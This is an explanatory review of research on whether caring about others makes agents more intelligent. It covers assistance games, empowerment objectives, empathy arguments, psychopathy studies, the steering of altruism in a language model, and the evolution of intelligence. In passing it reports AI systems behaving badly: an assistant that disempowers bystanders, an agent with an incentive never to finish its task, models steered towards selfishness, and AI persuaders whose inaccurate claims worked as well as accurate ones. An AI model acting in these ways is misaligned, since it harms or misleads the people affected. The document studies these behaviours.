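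Under certain conditions, greater empowerment provably guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward people obtain. One condition is that people's goals are spread evenly over everything they might want. This resembles the case of the helper with two doors, which opens both because either could be the right one.

In a grid where the assistant can move obstacles out of a simulated human's way, their method clearly beat the alternatives once there were many obstacles. They also tested it in Overcooked, a game about preparing meals in an awkward kitchen. The rewards in three kitchens were as follows:

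| Kitchen | Empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | Inferring the human's reward | Older empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant that tried to infer the human's reward did only slightly better than random actions in Asymmetric Advantages, no better in Coordination Ring and much worse in Cramped Room. In Cramped Room, like the helper whose clues are right 65% of the time, it would have done better not to guess what the human wanted. This shows that a poor model of someone's wishes can be worse than none, but it isn't evidence against accurate inference.

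Myers and colleagues tested their assistant only with simulated humans, and it has to be able to see the human's actions. They also note that empowerment can conflict with what people want. A couple who have a child will have fewer options for their holidays, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having the child.

A more recent version helps real programmers. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. For each training example, they took code that a person had written and kept the longest continuation that satisfied

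−log p(continuation | code so far) < η

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the continuation and η is a threshold. If the threshold corresponds to a probability of one half, the assistant learns to keep writing for as long as the whole continuation is more likely than not. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to the alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

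Ellis and colleagues avoid having to infer the programmer's goal. But they rely on a language model that can predict what programmers write, an ability it gained from an enormous amount of human writing. Their method still involves a sort of understanding, although the helping objective didn't produce it.

Goal-free help has another weakness when more than two parties are involved. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to grids in which an assistant moves boxes to empower a user. They measured the bystander's loss as

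D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's total empowerment over a game, and the reference assistant might, for example, move at random. The loss was positive in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. Something similar could happen in an office if a manager's scheduling assistant reserved all the good meeting rooms just in case. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective would give the assistant a reason to avoid this, but it would then have to trade one person's options against another's, without knowing which options either of them cares about.

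### Returning the key

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took a more direct approach and gave the agent information about what others want. When two agents act at the same time, the first agent's objective is

r = α₁ · r(own) + α₂ · E[r(other)]

The numbers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". E[r(other)] is the other agent's reward, averaged over the designer's guesses about what that agent wants. Setting both coefficients to 1 gives the two rewards equal weight, as an angle of 45° does in the formula for social value orientation.

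The objective was tested in a grid where two agents each have to make a box. An agent has to collect wood and a hammer, then unlock a factory with the only key. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 points if it never gets the key.

| α₂ (with α₁ = 1) | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

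If the first agent cares almost nothing for the other, it makes its box and leaves with the key. By returning the key, it would lose 1 point and save the other agent 90, so it does this once α₂ exceeds 1/90. This is an angle of about 0.6°, which is barely prosocial. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first. It loses 8 points and saves the other 8, so the extra care changes who waits but does not change the total.

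More care can also lead to strange priorities. In another example, one agent loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. A second agent that cares a little about the owner takes a longer route. With a caring coefficient of 10, the second agent instead spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer route.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues didn't try to solve the problem of learning what others want. In another version of their objective, the agent receives its reward for others' future welfare only when it finishes its own task, so if it has harmed them, it may have an incentive never to finish. They also point out that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. A coefficient of 1 doesn't mean equal concern if one agent's rewards are in the tens and another's are in the thousands.

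The first agent also learns very little. The reward formula contains information about the other agent's goals, but the trained policy might contain only the habit of putting the key back. Similarly, the prosocial agents in Coins could do well with the rule "leave the other colour alone". Someone or something has to know what is good for others, but that may be the programmer who writes the reward, in which case the agent can behave considerately without knowing why.

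### What kind of understanding would helping teach?

These experiments are consistent with a narrower claim, that an agent can give crude help with little understanding of the person but usually needs more to help better. An assistant in Minecraft can dig a house's foundations with very little idea of the finished design, but it can't add the right decorations without knowing what the person has in mind. Whether an agent learns to understand the person depends on how much the task rewards that understanding and on whether an easier strategy works nearly as well, such as keeping the person's options open, following a simple rule, or doing nothing.

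Step 4 of the argument also requires the understanding to be useful elsewhere. AssistanceZero's understanding does generalise to some extent, to new houses and new people. But its model of what somebody wants is a list of probabilities for ten types of block at each position in a grid, which would be useless for helping the same person cook dinner.

Assistance games also exercise only part of theory of mind. The robot practises working out what people want, but gets much less practice at working out what they believe or feel. In a standard game, the human knows the goal and can see the state of the world, so the robot never has to notice that the human is mistaken about where something is. It doesn't have to recognise fear or disappointment either, unless these affect the reward.

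A wider range of tasks might teach something more general. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tried, using assistance games to train language models. One model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and because the tasks could be about almost anything, it couldn't rely on a list of block types.

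A language model already knows a great deal about people because it has learned to predict what they write. A helping objective might teach it more about them, or only teach it to use what it already knows. Researchers could test whether the reward for helping matters by training a second copy on the same conversations and rewarding it only for guessing the hidden task correctly. If this copy came to understand people as well as the one rewarded for helping, any improvement would have come from practice at working out what people want, and the reward for helping would have added nothing.

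## Can an agent understand others without caring about them?

If an agent can understand people without caring about them, a selfish agent can gain whatever ability that understanding brings, and caring adds no further ability. One example would be the saboteur in the assistance game, which benefits from knowing what the human wants.

If a good enough understanding of people always led to caring about them, nobody could build a selfish agent that understood people that well. But this wouldn't show that caring makes agents more intelligent, because the caring would result from the understanding, not produce it.

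### From predicting fear to minding it

White (2026), in *Why superintelligence is necessarily empathetic*, argues that at the highest levels of intelligence an agent can't understand others without caring about them, and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore wrong. White, who founded an AI company, calls this idea the Empathy Constraint. The essay isn't academic research, and the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected it when White submitted it. But White sets out the argument step by step and openly acknowledges its weakest step.

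White treats intelligence as the ability to model the world, and holds that a good model compresses past observations into something short that also predicts new cases. People are complicated to model because their behaviour depends on beliefs, fears and goals that nobody can observe directly, and because they also model whoever is modelling them. White argues that the most efficient way to predict people is to simulate their minds, and that this kind of simulation is "functionally identical to empathy". An extremely intelligent system would need extremely accurate simulations, so White concludes that it would have to have empathy.

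White acknowledges that this is only cognitive empathy so far, and appeals to coherence to get from understanding to action. On this view, a superintelligent system would represent suffering in detail because suffering affects what people do. If it gave suffering no weight in its decisions, its goals would contradict its model of the world.

This runs together two kinds of weight. A standard formula for choosing between actions is

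value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) · U(outcome)

where the sum covers everything that might happen, P is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is, and U is how much the agent wants it. Understanding people improves P. Caring about them means that their wellbeing counts in U.

Suppose an insurance seller earns 10 on each policy sold, and each policy is worth exactly what it costs the customer. After a calm pitch, any customer buys with probability 0.4. After a frightening pitch, anxious customers buy with probability 0.7 and relaxed customers with probability 0.2. Half of the customers are anxious. A seller who can't tell them apart does best by frightening everyone, which earns 4.5 per customer on average. A seller who can tell them apart frightens only the anxious ones and earns 5.5.

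The more perceptive seller's decisions depend heavily on customers' fear, although that fear has no weight in the seller's goals. These two facts are consistent. If a frightening pitch causes an anxious customer 5 units of distress, the seller will switch to the calm pitch only if that distress has a weight above 0.6 in U. Reading customers more accurately does not raise that weight.

White partly concedes that an agent can understand others without caring about them, noting that a chess grandmaster can model an opponent's strategy perfectly without trying to help the opponent win. White then describes three pressures that might push a superintelligent system from modelling others towards caring about them.

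White argues that a system that improves itself will keep revising its concepts, so a goal based on a crude concept such as "paperclip" may not survive. White expects a goal based on the experiences of agents to last longer, because those experiences are a deep feature of the world. But the goal of making everyone suffer uses the same concepts as the goal of making everyone flourish, so it should last just as long. White also cites Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system, but the theorem doesn't determine what the regulator should aim for.

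White also argues that agents benefit from cooperating. Even a very powerful system can't be sure it will never meet an equal, so a reputation for treating weaker agents well could be valuable. This gives the system a reason to behave well whenever others might find out. But unless others can distinguish real care from a good imitation, it doesn't give the system a reason to care.

Finally, White argues that suffering people resist and conspire, which makes the world harder to predict, whereas flourishing people cooperate. But heavily sedated people would be even easier to predict. White would answer that an open-ended intelligence wants a complex world to learn from. That may be so, but an agent could have an accurate model of people without wanting that.

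White ends with a weaker claim, that empathy is an "attractor" rather than a constraint, meaning that intelligent systems tend towards it as they grow. White also claims that no structural pressure pushes the other way, but the insurance seller's profits create such a pressure.

### One circuit for two people

Ilya Sutskever, a founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, suggested a more specific mechanism on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He thinks the empathy people feel, even for animals, emerges because we model others with the same circuit we use to model ourselves, which he considers the most efficient way to do it. He made this point while arguing that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, since he expects the AI to be sentient itself.

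This could supply the step that White's argument lacks. Suppose an agent registers its own pain and others' pain with the same circuit, and activity in that circuit makes it try to stop the pain. Seeing someone else get hurt would then move the agent to act, and it would need extra machinery to stay indifferent. But it needs some of that machinery anyway, to tell who is in pain. And even if the agent recognises all pain with one circuit, a separate circuit might decide what to do about it, and that one might respond only to the agent's own body.

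Later in the interview, Sutskever says it is mysterious how evolution gave people social desires, such as wanting to be in good standing with others. He feels strongly that these desires are "baked in", although the brain has no sensor for social standing as it does for smell. He once speculated that evolution might have marked a fixed place in the brain as the thing to care about, but he rejected this because people who had half of their brain removed in childhood still have all the usual regions in the remaining half. Wanting approval isn't the same as caring about others, but if evolution had to build in the desire for approval, efficient modelling may not be enough to produce care.

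### Agents that get hungry

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested whether an agent that can see its partner's need will do anything about it. Each agent has an energy level and tries to keep it near a set point. Its drive, D, measures how far it is from that point, and its reward at each step is

r = β · (D before − D after)

where β is a constant. An agent therefore earns reward by eating when it is hungry.

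The simplest of their three environments imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step can eat it or pass it to the other, the partner, which can't do anything. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy turns low with a probability of 10% per step. The game ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man trained four kinds of possessor:

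- With no empathy, it sees only its own energy.
- With cognitive empathy, it also sees its partner's energy.
- With affective empathy, it doesn't see its partner's energy, but its partner's drive is added to its own.
- With full empathy, it has both.

The added drive is what Yoshida and Man call homeostatic coupling:

D = D(own) + 0.5 · D(partner)

They chose the weight of 0.5 themselves, which corresponds to an angle of about 27° in the formula for social value orientation. In this environment, an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, so feeding a hungry partner reduces a coupled possessor's drive by about 1.5. If both are hungry, the possessor gains twice as much by eating first as by feeding its partner first. Without coupling, it gains nothing by feeding its partner, even if it can see that the partner is hungry.

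In this game, possessors with only cognitive empathy understood their partners' needs but rarely passed them food. Possessors with no empathy rarely did either, and both groups' games stayed short. Possessors with affective empathy, alone or combined with cognitive empathy, kept their partners alive. Those with affective empathy alone passed food often but wastefully, because they couldn't see when their partners needed it. Those with both were more likely to pass food when their partners' energy was low.

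The second environment is a row of five squares, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other, so the possessor has to carry the food across. In the third, both agents move around an open field, and each step carries a small risk of an accident that leaves one of them unable to move until the other feeds it. The agents still learned to help only when there was coupling, even in the field, where either might be the next to need rescuing.

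Coupling is itself a prosocial objective, so it is unsurprising that coupled agents help. The informative result is that uncoupled agents didn't, and this result depends partly on the reward. Over a whole game, the rewards add up to roughly β times the difference between the starting and final drive, so an agent that keeps itself fed gains almost nothing from a longer game. If Yoshida and Man had rewarded each step of survival instead, even a selfish possessor would have had a reason to feed its partner, because the partner's death ends the game for both.

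### Reading a partner's face

The extended version of this work, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), comes close to testing Sutskever's idea. Animals can't see each other's energy levels, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward display of five numbers, much as a face might show hunger. A fixed, randomly generated network, the same for both agents, computes the display from the agent's energy. The possessor observes both its own energy and its own display, so it can learn a decoder that infers energy from the display. It then applies this decoder to its partner's display.

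The results in the row of squares, averaged over 20 runs, show how many steps both agents survived:

| How the possessor uses its partner's display | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the raw display | 356 | 368 |
| Sees the decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled to the decoded energy | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled, and sees the raw display | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupled, and sees the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

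A partner's energy falls by 0.003 per step, and it dies at −1, so a partner that starts at the set point of 0 and never eats lasts about 333 steps. Partners of the uncoupled possessors lived no longer than this. One group of these possessors interpreted their partner's hunger with the same network they had trained on their own hunger, and they still let the partner starve. Modelling another agent with one's own circuit was therefore not enough to keep the partner alive; the result also had to feed into the possessor's drive. However, these are tiny networks reading a single number, and a brain might not keep modelling and drive so separate.

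The possessor didn't learn to read its partner from coupling either. The decoder learned from the possessor's own body, in the same way whether or not the possessor had any reason to help. Some coupled possessors also helped with an untrained decoder, although much less reliably. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and can't fully explain it. They suspect it has to do with energy being continuous in this environment, since it didn't happen in the first one.

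### What psychopathy shows

Psychopathy is a set of traits, including callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness, that people have to varying degrees. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (2023) recounts an "emotion paradox" from early descriptions of psychopathy, in which highly psychopathic people can understand emotional information but can't use it to guide their behaviour. If that is right, they are examples of people who understand others without caring about them.

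The largest body of evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that people can understand others without caring about them. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Those who scored higher in psychopathy were 0.40 standard deviations lower in affective empathy and 0.22 lower in cognitive empathy. Groups defined by antisocial behaviour were 0.11 lower in affective empathy and 0.43 lower in cognitive empathy. The two kinds of empathy are therefore partly separable, but psychopathy goes with less of both.

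*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) covers only studies that tested people's understanding of others with tasks. Across 42 studies and 7,463 people, the correlation between psychopathic traits and performance was −0.126, so the traits account for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Other reviews have found much stronger links for schizophrenia and depression. The correlation was slightly stronger for callous and manipulative traits than for impulsive and antisocial ones. Results varied widely between studies, and most studies were small. The median study had about a 22% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

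Some studies find that people who care less about others understand them no worse. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes a study of 110 adults in which psychopathic traits were associated with weaker emotional responses to others and autistic traits with worse perspective-taking, but neither set of traits was associated with both. *Dissecting empathy* describes two earlier studies that found the same contrast in children. *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (Gillespie and Abu-Akel, 2025) found that among 92 healthy adults, the more callous were less likely to read too much into other people's minds.

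Brain scans of people with psychopathy have not settled the question. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 prisoners and concluded that imagining another person in pain does not evoke empathy in those with psychopathy. But *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, a review, describes another experiment in which people with psychopathy responded less to scenes of hand movements, but the reduction was smaller when the experimenters told them to empathise, so they may be capable of more empathy than they normally use. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed research on that brain region, which is often linked to psychopathy, and found mostly no relationship.

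Psychopathy is therefore poor evidence that someone could understand others perfectly and feel nothing for them. But it does suggest that people can differ greatly in how much they care about others while differing little in how well they understand them, which would be surprising if either depended closely on the other. White replies that con artists and other manipulators understand people only partially, and that complete understanding would be different. No study of people can rule this out, because nobody understands anyone completely.

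A lack of care might still explain the small deficit in understanding, because people who care less about others may pay less attention to them and so get less practice at understanding them. If so, care would improve understanding by giving people a reason to pay attention, but other incentives, such as a sales commission, can also give them a reason.

### Generosity and persuasion in language models

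Language models let researchers approximate an experiment they can't do on people, in which they turn down a subject's concern for others and then test what the subject still understands. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal activity behind generous choices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with freely available weights. They used the Dictator Game, in which a player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The model gave 49.1% on average when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. With neither word, it gave 46.4%, compared with about 28% for people.

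A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Zhang and colleagues picked out the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. They then ran the model with one prompt while giving some of these features the values they had under the other. With the generous prompt, changing the features most active in step-by-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing those most active in quick, associative judgements reduced it by only 1.0 point. Features linked to strategy, which promoted words such as "minimal" or "equal", had substantial effects, while those linked to sentiment, which promoted words such as "sad" or "fun", had little effect.

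Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a single adjustment that pushes the model towards generosity or selfishness without any mention of either in the prompt. In the Trust Game, where an investor sends money to another player in the hope of getting some back, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. It invested 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed towards selfishness.

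These features affect what the model does, but they may represent a rule about fair shares more than concern for anyone. In the Ultimatum Game, a responder who rejects an offer leaves both players with nothing. Pushing the model towards generosity also raised the lowest offer it would accept. A responder who cared only about the other player's payoff would accept any offer that left that player with something.

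The adjustment barely changed the model's answers to three short reasoning problems. This suggests that its generosity can change without its reasoning changing, although three problems are far too few to measure general capability. Zhang and colleagues didn't test theory of mind, but they could by asking the model what characters in a story believe, before and after pushing it towards selfishness. If its answers stayed equally accurate, that would be more direct evidence that a model can lose its generosity and keep its understanding of others.

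Language models can already influence people towards whatever end a developer chooses. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's political views more than elite debaters did, and raised over three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. The advantage seems to have come mainly from the number of factual claims the systems made rather than from better insight into people. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the experimenters limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

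## What do evolution and child development show?

People are unusually intelligent and unusually helpful, so human evolution is an obvious place to look for a link between the two. Intelligence also needs explaining because the brain uses so much energy. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, point out that the human brain makes up only 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's oxygen and 25% of its glucose. Natural selection would not have kept such a demanding organ unless it helped people survive and reproduce enough to make up for the energy it used.

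According to the social intelligence hypothesis, intelligence evolved mainly because it helped our ancestors deal with one another. In the competitive version, often called Machiavellian intelligence, the benefit comes from outwitting rivals, which doesn't require caring about them. An ape that can tell where a stronger ape is looking can take food while the stronger ape is looking away. Once many apes can do this, it becomes useful to hide food from them, so each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last.

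Moll and Tomasello (2007) accept that competition explains much of primates' social intelligence, but argue that the skills peculiar to humans come from cooperation. They call this the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who thought that children learn to think by taking part in activities with other people. Its central idea is shared intentionality, which roughly means pursuing a goal as "we" rather than as separate individuals. Great apes can tell what others are attending to, and they collaborate flexibly. But in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, Tomasello (2022) argues that, unlike young children, they don't seem to form joint goals that commit both partners.

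Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2007), in *Understanding of intentions, shared intentions*, add that this takes a motivation to share mental states as well as skill at reading intentions. So a motive plays a part in the cooperative version. But wanting to share a goal with someone is different from caring about their welfare. Two burglars can share a plan and keep track of what the other has noticed, while each intends to run off with all the money.

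Either version might explain why people are good at dealing with people, but that alone doesn't show that social skill leads to general capability. A comparison of children with apes suggests that it doesn't do so automatically. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did better on the social tests, but the children and chimpanzees had very similar skills with the physical world, such as understanding space, objects and causes.

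Human adults are much better than chimpanzees at physics. Tomasello (2007) attributes the difference to learning through other people and collaborating with them, "not more individual brainpower". On this view, social skills improve other skills indirectly. A child who can follow a teacher's attention can learn to count, and counting is useful for tasks that involve nobody else.

### Networks that evolve while playing games

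McNally and colleagues used a simulation to find out whether cooperation could favour larger brains. Their players met repeatedly in one of two games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the snowdrift game, named after two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Each would prefer the other to do the shovelling, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The payoffs in each round were as follows:

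| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 1 for the cooperator, 7 for the defector | 2 for the cooperator, 8 for the defector |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |

Each player was a small neural network that received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next one. It could have up to ten computation nodes and ten memory nodes between its input and output, and mutations added or removed them. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of these nodes. A network with none made the same move in every round.

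Every network in a population of 50 played all the others. A network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its nodes, and fitter networks had more offspring. McNally and colleagues ran the simulation for 50,000 generations, ten times for each game. They measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and number of nodes, which is positive when larger networks tend to be fitter.

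Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was rising from the level expected of players who meet only once, which was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 23% in the snowdrift game. Tit-for-tat, a simple strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, shows why. Among constant defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 point in the first round and then gets 2 per round like everyone else. When two tit-for-tat players meet, both get 6 per round. Memory therefore helps when some partners will cooperate in return and others won't.

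Nodes stop being worth having when nearly every network cooperates. A network that always cooperates then gets 6 per round and loses nothing to nodes, because it has none, so such networks spread. Defectors can then get 7 per round by exploiting them, and cooperation collapses. The simulated populations went through cycles of this kind.

Intelligent strategies could also select for more intelligence. In the snowdrift game, the more networks resembled tit-for-tat, the stronger the selection for intelligence (a rank correlation of 0.20). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this correlation was 0.55 when at least half of the moves were cooperative. When cooperation was rarer, the correlation was slightly negative, and the selection pressure came from strategies that cooperated only a little. Some networks learned to detect constant defectors and stop cooperating with them. Others appeared trustworthy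 by cooperating at first, then defected. No single strategy drove the selection for intelligence, because each new one changed which strategies would succeed next.

Natural selection rewarded the networks for their own payoffs throughout, which corresponds to θ = 0° in the formula for social value orientation, so the simulation tests cooperation and not care. If McNally and colleagues had instead given each network the sum of both players' payoffs, as at 45°, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have added 4 points to its score whatever the other player did (12 instead of 8, or 8 instead of 4). In the snowdrift game, cooperating would have added 8 points against a defector and made no difference against a cooperator. The networks could then have played both games perfectly by always cooperating, which takes no nodes, so caring about the other player's payoff would have made them less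 intelligent.

Natural selection can favour helping close relatives unconditionally because they share genes, and McNally and colleagues suggest that this may hinder the evolution of intelligence. Ants and bees cooperate a great deal with very small brains. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) modelled agents that could act on intuition or deliberate. The successful cooperators cooperated by intuition and used deliberation to switch to defection when it benefited them more.

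The simulation doesn't support the claim that intelligence produces care either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of more intelligent networks cooperated slightly less on average (a correlation of −0.23), and in the snowdrift game intelligence made almost no difference. Intelligence did lead to greater extremes of cooperation. By contrast, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues found that cooperation emerged among agents that could work out others' motives and cooperated with those they judged to be like themselves. This strategy is also conditional, and it depends on understanding others' motives.

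In both of McNally and colleagues' games, helping is easy. The helper has two possible moves and the kind one is always the same, so no player has to work out what the other needs. The number of nodes in a network measures how complicated its behaviour could be, not how well it would do at other tasks, and these networks only played these games.

### Helpless infants

Looking after a baby is much harder than choosing to cooperate. *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (Piantadosi and Kidd, 2016) argues that this difficulty may have helped drive human evolution. A baby's head can only be so large at birth, so a species with larger adult brains has to give birth earlier in development. Its babies are more helpless, and parents need more intelligence to keep them alive. That favours still larger brains, which require still earlier births.

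In their model, a child first has to survive birth, which becomes unlikely if its head has a radius of much more than 5.5 cm. It then has to survive childhood:

P(surviving childhood) = e^(−γM/I)

Here M is the time from birth to maturity, I is the parent's intelligence, and γ sets how dangerous childhood is. If a child has a 50% chance of surviving, doubling the parent's intelligence raises that chance to 71%. If childhood also becomes twice as long, the chance falls back to 50%. Piantadosi and Kidd assume that mutations which enlarge the brain usually raise intelligence too.

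Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 individuals over 100 generations. Populations that started with large enough brains and early enough births evolved even larger brains and earlier births. Those that started with late births tended to evolve smaller brains and later births. The results are sensitive to the model's settings, and Piantadosi and Kidd present them as showing that runaway selection is possible, not that it happened. If it did happen, it would help explain why human-level intelligence evolved in a mammal, because an animal that lays eggs can have a large brain without fitting a large skull through a birth canal.

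They then looked for the predicted pattern in 23 genera (groups of closely related species) of living non-human primates. They used weaning age to measure how helpless infants are, and combined results from many cognitive tests to measure adult intelligence. Genera that weaned their young later tended to be more intelligent, with a Kendall correlation of 0.62. Ignoring ties, this means the genus that weaned later also scored higher in about 81% of pairs. The relationship remained after they allowed for shared ancestry. When they controlled for 18 measures of brain and body size, one at a time, weaning age still predicted intelligence significantly in 16 cases and narrowly missed significance in the other two.

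This is evidence about general capability, because the tests didn't measure caregiving. But it doesn't show what causes what. A more complex brain may take longer to build, or a long childhood may give an animal more time to learn. Weaning age is also a poor measure of how demanding infants are from day to day. In Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?*, anthropologist Chet Sherwood thought that the study formalised an idea his field had discussed for a long time, and anthropologist Wenda Trevathan argued that it oversimplified the relationship between parents' intelligence and infants' survival.

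Still, this is probably the best case from evolution for a link between care and intelligence. The intelligence needed to keep a baby alive is useful only to a parent who cares about the baby. Celeste Kidd told the University of Rochester (2016) that theory of mind is especially helpful for looking after an infant who can't talk. But the model has no variable for how much parents care. In effect, all parents in it try equally hard, and the more intelligent ones succeed more often. The difficulty of the task creates the demand for intelligence, and another task that mattered as much for survival might do the same.

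### Many carers

Human mothers also get more help than most other ape mothers. Fathers, siblings, grandparents or unrelated adults help raise the young, which biologists call cooperative breeding. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy and others have argued that this changed our ancestors' psychology. A baby that depends on several people has to keep their interest and judge which of them will help, and the adults have to coordinate with one another. Piantadosi and Kidd regard this argument as compatible with their own account, since more helpless babies would make shared care more valuable.

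*Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* uses this reasoning to question Tomasello's explanation. Natural selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits, so the advantages that cooperation and culture give people today don't explain why our ancestors first became more inclined to cooperate than the ancestors of chimpanzees. Shared childcare might explain this, because it would have rewarded babies for engaging with others long before there was much culture to learn.

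The main difficulty for the cooperative breeding hypothesis is that other cooperative breeders are not especially intelligent. Among marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, fathers and older siblings carry the infants. Chimpanzee mothers do most of the work alone, yet chimpanzees are much better than marmosets at solving problems. Defenders reply that shared care adds a willingness to help and share information, and that this produced human intelligence only because our ancestors were already as clever as other apes. If they are right, shared care did not raise intelligence by itself.

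In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik writes of an "intelligence of care" shared by parents, teachers and therapists. She argues that carers extend their own interests to include the other person's, rather than trading one against the other as people do in most theories of cooperation, and that doing so is "a challenging cognitive task". A good parent also has to keep a child safe while leaving the child free to form goals the parent might not share.

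This resembles the argument that caring for others enlarges an agent's light cone, but Gopnik offers it as an observation about people and doesn't test it. If good care is cognitively demanding, then intelligence makes people better carers, but that doesn't imply that caring makes them more intelligent. Gopnik's description gives a clearer reason to expect benefits for the child, who gets knowledge from earlier generations and a safe place to experiment, and might become more intelligent as a result.

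### Kind children and good marks

Children start to help others very early. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes research by the psychologist Felix Warneken in which 18-month-olds spontaneously handed over objects that were out of the adults' reach or opened doors for adults whose hands were full. Children can't pass the Sally-Anne test until years later. To pass, they must realise that Sally will look for an object where she left it, although someone moved it while she was away. Some understanding of goals is therefore enough for this sort of help, even before children understand beliefs.

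Several studies have followed children to see whether the more helpful ones do better at school. The best known is *Prosocial foundations of children's academic achievement* (Caprara, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 2000). Teachers, classmates and the children themselves rated how often eight- and nine-year-olds cooperated, helped, shared and consoled others. More prosocial children had better marks five years later, while early aggression had no significant effect. The statistical model accounted for 35% of the variation in later achievement. Surprisingly, early achievement didn't predict later achievement once the model took prosocial behaviour into account.

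The whole model accounts for that 35%, and a well-behaved child may have other advantages. In *Adolescents' Prosocial Behavior Predicts Good Grades Beyond Intelligence and Personality Traits*, Gerbino, Zuffianò and colleagues tried to separate prosocial behavior from such advantages in two studies in Genzano, a town near Rome.

In the first study, 165 pupils rated how often their classmates helped, consoled, shared and showed sympathy. Earlier marks, intelligence, personality, sex and family background accounted for 70.8% of the variation in marks a year later. Prosocial behaviour added 1.3 percentage points, which was only borderline significant. The second study followed 927 pupils for five years but did not measure their intelligence. The other factors accounted for 32.3% of the variation, and prosocial behaviour added 1.7 points. More than half of the pupils were missing from the final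 assessment, and classmates had rated these missing pupils as less prosocial than the rest.

The first study also included a nonverbal reasoning test, which is a closer measure of general capability than school marks. Prosocial behaviour was significantly correlated with marks, but Gerbino and colleagues don't list intelligence among its correlates. Some earlier studies did find a modest link with intelligence, especially in younger children. Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to caring about others, didn't predict marks in either study once the other factors were included.

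Gerbino and colleagues suggest that helpful pupils have more friends and better relationships with their teachers, and so get more support. Zasso, Gaggero and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher–Student Closeness in the Relationship Between Prosocial Behavior*, also found that prosocial behaviour may affect marks through how close pupils feel to their teachers. This benefit of kindness would depend on how other people react. A teacher who likes a pupil might explain fractions again, and might also mark the pupil's work a little generously.

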